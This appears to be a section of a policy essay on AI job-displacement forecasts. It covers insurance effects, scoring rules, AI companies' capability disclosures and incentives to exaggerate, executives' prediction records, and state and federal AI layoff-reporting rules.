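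If a perfect forecast is published before the workers sign, those in the safe occupation will refuse to share their income. Total income stays the same, but the forecast replaces each worker's certain $60,000 with a gamble worth $44,700. Before knowing what the forecast would show, every worker would therefore pay up to $15,300 to stop its publication.

This assumes that nobody can use the warning. If the threatened workers can retrain in time and earn $40,000 instead of $20,000, the gamble is worth about $63,200, and everyone is better off with the forecast than with the insurance. The forecast and the insurance are equally good if retraining raises their pay to $36,000. Hirshleifer's objection is therefore strongest for people who can do little with a warning, such as a 60-year-old with highly specialized skills, and weakest for students who have not yet chosen a career.

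It is best to arrange the insurance before publishing the forecast. If the workers have already agreed to share their income, and those in the threatened occupation then retrain and earn $40,000, everyone gets $70,000. But workers who must share the extra income from retraining have less reason to retrain, so the agreement might have to let them keep some of it.

Few workers can currently buy private insurance against automation, so public forecasts could do little damage to that market. Public programs such as unemployment benefits and wage insurance are also less vulnerable to forecasts, because a government can require everyone to contribute, including people who have learned that their jobs are safe. Those people might still vote against a program they no longer expect to need, which is a reason to set up such programs while most voters are still unsure who will use them.

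### Publishing ranges and keeping score

Forecasters could reduce several of these problems by publishing ranges. The Bureau gives a single number for each occupation, while warning that the number doesn't reflect the uncertainty of long-term predictions. It could add a range based on the errors in its past projections, and widen it for occupations that AI might transform. Students could then weigh the risk against their own circumstances, and would be less likely to all make the same choice than if they saw a single number. For example, someone who can train cheaply might accept a one in four chance that a third of the jobs will disappear, a risk that might deter someone who would have to borrow heavily.

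Wide ranges are useful only if they are honest, since a forecaster can avoid being wrong by giving a range that covers almost every outcome. Regular scoring discourages this. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event has a 70 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.30 for reporting 100 percent, and 0.25 for reporting 50 percent, so they do best by reporting what they believe.

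Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 until then, which is too late for a student choosing in 2026. Forecasts for 2027 will give earlier evidence about which forecasters deserve trust, but someone who predicts next year's employment well may not be good at predicting a technological change nine years away. Metaculus acknowledges that its questions about jobs extend further into the future than most of the questions on which it built its record.

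Scoring also can't provide information that forecasters don't have. AI companies make their own predictions and may know about systems still in testing, while most outside forecasters have to guess what those systems will be able to do.

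## Whether AI companies' disclosures could reduce the costs

AI companies could share more of what they know about systems still in testing. A capability disclosure is a developer's public statement of what its systems can do or are expected to do, and when. More of these statements could help people choose a career or decide how many apprentices to take, if the statements are credible. But most would reduce only the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do the work, while workers and employers mainly need to know when it will be adopted.

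### What the companies know

| Disclosure | What outsiders had in late 2026 | What it could narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for released models | Plenty, and they could run their own tests | Little, because the models are already in use |
| Test results for unreleased models | A few summary scores | The capability date, by some months |
| Internal forecasts of capability | A few dates, mostly for AI research itself | The capability date, by a year or more if accurate |
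| Records of how customers use the systems | Summaries by task, but little about particular employers | The adoption date |

Companies describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card, and anyone who doubts the results can try the model. Outsiders can't check claims about unreleased models or internal forecasts in this way.

Customer records are the most relevant to jobs. If insurers went from using AI to draft letters about claims to letting it settle claims with nobody checking, the AI company could see the change in its records before any claims clerk lost a job. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some usage data, which Steele and Cruz used for their exposure score. But a record of what someone asked an AI model to do doesn't show whether that person's employer later hired fewer people, which only the employer knows.

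### What they had published by December 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the pretraining loss of his company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his own company's chart on December 4. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data.

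*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's charts include models from August, September and November that the company had not released. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model on a combined measure of capability, so the public learned of a large improvement before it could use the model. For the August model, the charts gave at most a few months' notice, while a Swiss apprenticeship takes three or four years.

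The charts would also be hard for an accountant to use, because nobody can tell from either the loss or Anthropic's combined measure how many bookkeeping errors a model would make. Kaplan points out that the loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. The combined measure is a private version of a public index from Epoch AI. It uses mostly Anthropic's own tests, so outsiders can't compare its scores directly with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes on the index.

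The disclosures showed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing power to train than outsiders had tended to assume, 机器之心 reports. Forecasts of AI progress based on the growth of computing power had therefore started from the wrong figure.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. The measures are meant to help the public follow AI development, and none covers other occupations.

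OpenAI's figures are a rare record of one occupation adopting AI. In June 2026 its AI agents did less work than its human researchers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that by early September the agents did 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labor. The median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. But OpenAI makes the software and employs people who are unusually good at using it, so a law firm or a hospital could take much longer to reach the same level.

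### Predictions and outcomes

Executives have made bolder predictions about other people's jobs. The table lists the latest date by which each one was supposed to come true and its status on December 5, 2026.

| Prediction | Latest date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90 percent of code (Dario Amodei, March 2025) | September 2025 | Missed, but probably true by March 2026 |
| AI may write essentially all code (Amodei, March 2025) | March 2026 | Date passed, with no agreed way to judge it |
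| An "intern-level" AI research assistant (Sam Altman, October 2025) | September 2026 | Met |
| AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines (Anthropic, March 2025) | Early 2027 | Open |
| Most white-collar tasks fully automated (Mustafa Suleyman, February 2026) | August 2027 | Open, but reworded in June 2026 |
| A "legitimate AI researcher" (Altman, October 2025) | March 2028 | Open |
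| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent (Amodei, 2025) | 2030 | Open |

The prediction about code shows how hard it can be to score a casual remark, because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the remark generously, considering only Anthropic's code, and still concluded about seven months later that the figure was too high. In March 2026 Daring Fireball revisited the remark in *Claim Chowder*, expecting to find it laughable, but judged that AI probably did write 90 percent of new lines of code by then.

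OpenAI's goal was also loosely worded. Altman had called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI now defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

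AI executives have been fairly good at predicting capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what leaders said would take six months took six to eighteen. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and had himself argued that progress would be fast, but he also reports his own wrong forecasts, most of which were too cautious.

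Executives have been worse at predicting AI's effect on jobs. In May 2026, Altman said that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off" (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). He misjudged this even though he knew OpenAI's unreleased models as well as anyone did, so showing those models to the public wouldn't have told people much about the effect on jobs.

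Suleyman mixed up the two dates in his prediction. He told the Financial Times that most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months" (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*). Fortune took this to mean that law and business graduates would have poor job prospects. In June he said that AI would take over mundane tasks in that period, but not white-collar jobs (Okemwa 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). A law student who changed plans in March because of the original remark could not have known whether Suleyman meant tasks or jobs.

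### Why companies might exaggerate

AI companies profit when investors and customers expect fast progress. In the interview where he made his prediction, Suleyman also said Microsoft hoped to win a large share of business customers with "professional-grade AGI", TechSpot reports. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by late October Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that commercial pressure can conflict with doing the right thing at every leading lab, including his own (The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job*).

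Companies also have reasons to play AI down. Senator Josh Hawley has supported his bill on AI layoffs by citing experts who project unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within five years, the range Amodei gave. An executive who sees a warning used to argue for regulation may give fewer warnings. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman all softened their predictions about jobs in May and June 2026. Their statements alone don't show whether they did so because few jobs had disappeared or because the warnings had become unpopular.

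In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when an informed party has different interests from its listeners and can lie without penalty. Suppose machines are equally likely to take over an occupation at any time in the next twenty years. A company knows the exact date, and the public wants to plan for it, but the company would prefer the public to plan for a date two years earlier. If people believed any date the company gave, it would announce a date two years early. If they added two years to correct for this, the company would announce an even earlier date, so no exact date is believable.

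The company can still credibly say "soon" or "late". In this example, "soon" has to mean within 14 years, so people who hear it plan for year 7, the middle of that range. Those who hear "late" plan for year 17. If the true date is year 14, the company wants people to plan for year 12, which is five years from both year 7 and year 17, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers "soon" for any earlier date and "late" for any later one, so it has no reason to lie. The public learns something, but much less than the company knows. If the company wanted people to plan for a date five or more years too early, the public would learn nothing from its statements.

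Real companies face some consequences for lying. Customers remember broken promises, and American law makes companies liable for false statements in share offerings. But bias in a company's forecast is harder to correct for because the public also has to guess its direction. A company may predict an early date to attract investors or a late one to avoid regulation.

### One prediction that everyone hears

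People may also rely too much on a prediction because they know that everyone else has heard it. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modeled this in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, people all hear the same public signal, each have some private information, and want both to be right and to act like others.

Suppose an executive says machines will take over an occupation in two years, while an employer expects it to take twelve, based on its own experience. Both sources are equally reliable. An employer who cared only about being right would plan for seven years. One who cared equally about being right and matching competitors would put two-thirds of the weight on the executive's statement, because competitors heard it too, and would plan for about five. If the executive is wrong, many employers make the same mistake at once and might all cut apprenticeships in the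 same year.

This applies better to investors and employers than to students. A student does better by choosing a field that others avoid, so she should give a widely known prediction less weight than its accuracy alone would justify.

Morris and Shin's model is a weak argument for secrecy. In the model, making public information more accurate does harm only if people care more about matching one another than about being right, and if their private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information. Few students have private information that precise about when AI will reach an occupation, so for most people the model supports more accurate public statements.

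### Better information from AI companies

AI companies could all test their models on the same occupational tasks. OpenAI's GDPval already covers 44 occupations. An outside body could test models before release on a similar set of tasks, kept secret so that companies can't train on them. The results would be more useful to accountants than a loss curve, especially if they included the cost of each task and the number of serious errors. Anthropic's planned outside evaluators could start by testing its unreleased models. The tests would still cover only tasks that someone can write down and grade.

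Executives could also give probabilities for events that they define in advance. A forecast such as "There is a 70 percent chance that AI will write 95 percent of the new code at our company by March" can be scored, whereas "We may be in a world where AI writes all the code" is compatible with any outcome. Scoring would penalize exaggeration, but a poor score would do little to deter a company that can raise billions by sounding confident. Scores would matter more if investors and journalists cited them whenever the executive made a new prediction.

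Confidential reporting would probably narrow the range of likely adoption dates more than any other kind of disclosure. AI companies could tell a statistical agency how much each business customer uses their systems and for what. The agency could compare this with the customer's payroll records and publish how hiring in each occupation changed, on average, after firms began to use AI heavily. There is a precedent for this, since employers already give the Bureau of Labor Statistics confidential payroll data. But because there are only a few large AI companies, published sales totals could reveal confidential information. If two companies supplied an industry and the agency published their total sales to it, each could subtract its own sales and learn its rival's. The agency could avoid this by publishing only the changes in hiring.

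In September 2026, US senators proposed disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce them (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). OpenAI has itself called for a requirement to publish progress toward self-improving AI. Such rules would produce better evidence about adoption if they also covered how customers use AI.

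### Reports from employers

Most proposed laws would require employers to report what has already happened. Hawley and Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* on November 5, 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. According to MeriTalk, it would require federal agencies and large companies to report every quarter on layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI. Three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said that AI will transform work but "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent". The bill had not become law by December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

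GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026, including this one. Some states have moved faster, as Giella (2026) describes in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | In force since 2025 | A checkbox for layoffs related to AI |
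| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Layoff notices that address whether AI was a cause |
| California's SB 951 | Signed, takes effect in July 2027 | Notice of mass layoffs caused by AI, with quarterly state summaries |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June, still unsigned in late August | Annual reports on AI's effects from firms with more than 50 employees |
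| Federal Clarity Act | Before Congress | Quarterly reports on layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining |

The New York act awaiting signature is the broadest of the state measures because it covers hiring and business practices and applies even without a layoff (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026).

No employer's notice cited AI in the year after New York added its checkbox. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded. The two figures cover different places and kinds of layoff, but such a large gap suggests that employers' explanations depend partly on their audience. Blaming AI can make a company look modern to investors, while citing it on a government form brings no such benefit and might bring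 trouble. Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, suspects that some technology companies are really reversing earlier overhiring.

Even honest reports would leave out jobs that employers never created, as happened with translators, and freelancers who lose clients, because they don't get a layoff notice. The Clarity Act's question about unfilled positions would help with the missing jobs, if employers could say why they hadn't filled them. Experts also told the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call, in *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), that the biggest change may be in what people do at work, not mass unemployment. A count of layoffs wouldn't capture that change, which would be easier to measure if employers reported headcount and new hires by occupation and left researchers to work out the cause.

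### Secrets, security, antitrust and alarm

AI companies can object that disclosure helps their competitors. Labs have long treated loss curves as among their most sensitive data, and a curve may reveal how good their methods are. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have now published loss curves, and a model's score on preparing tax returns reveals less than a loss curve about how to build a model. Customer records are more sensitive, because a bank may not want rivals to know what it is automating, so AI companies have a good reason to give these records to a statistical agency in confidence.

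Security is a better reason to keep some capabilities secret. Detailed results on hacking or biological weapons could help attackers, and news that a company has an unusually strong model could attract thieves. Companies could withhold the hacking and weapons results and still publish results on bookkeeping.

Antitrust law can also limit what AI companies disclose. If rival companies told each other when they planned to release their models, they could use the information to avoid competing. They could reduce this risk by reporting separately to an agency that publishes the results after a delay. A law requiring the reports would give them more legal protection than a private agreement would.

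Disclosure could also frighten people out of good careers, as Hinton's remark about radiology might have. But executives already make alarming predictions, and withholding the evidence wouldn't stop them. A company could reduce the harm by stating whether it is predicting what a machine will be able to do or how many people employers will need. If it is predicting how many people employers will need, it could give a range or admit that it doesn't know.

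### When only the capability date is known

Even if every disclosure were honest and the public knew exactly when a machine would be reliable enough for a job, cutting costs, winning legal permission and reorganizing firms would still take another three to thirty years, according to the invented figures used earlier.

Knowing the capability date may not change anyone's plans. The $150,000 training course pays for itself if the machines take over after about nine years. Even if a company proved that its machine was reliable enough today, the chance of adoption within nine years would be less than 10 percent, assuming that the steps are independent and each is equally likely to take any length of time in its range. The student should train anyway, so the announcement would be worth nothing to her. Evidence that employers could reorganize in two years instead of fifteen might be worth a great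 deal.

Narayanan goes further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), arguing that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His view depends on the later steps staying slow. If very capable AI sped them all up, a company's capability date would become a much better guide to jobs. There are some signs of faster adoption. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4 percent. But a person still does each AI-assisted task, so the figure doesn't show when employers will need fewer people.
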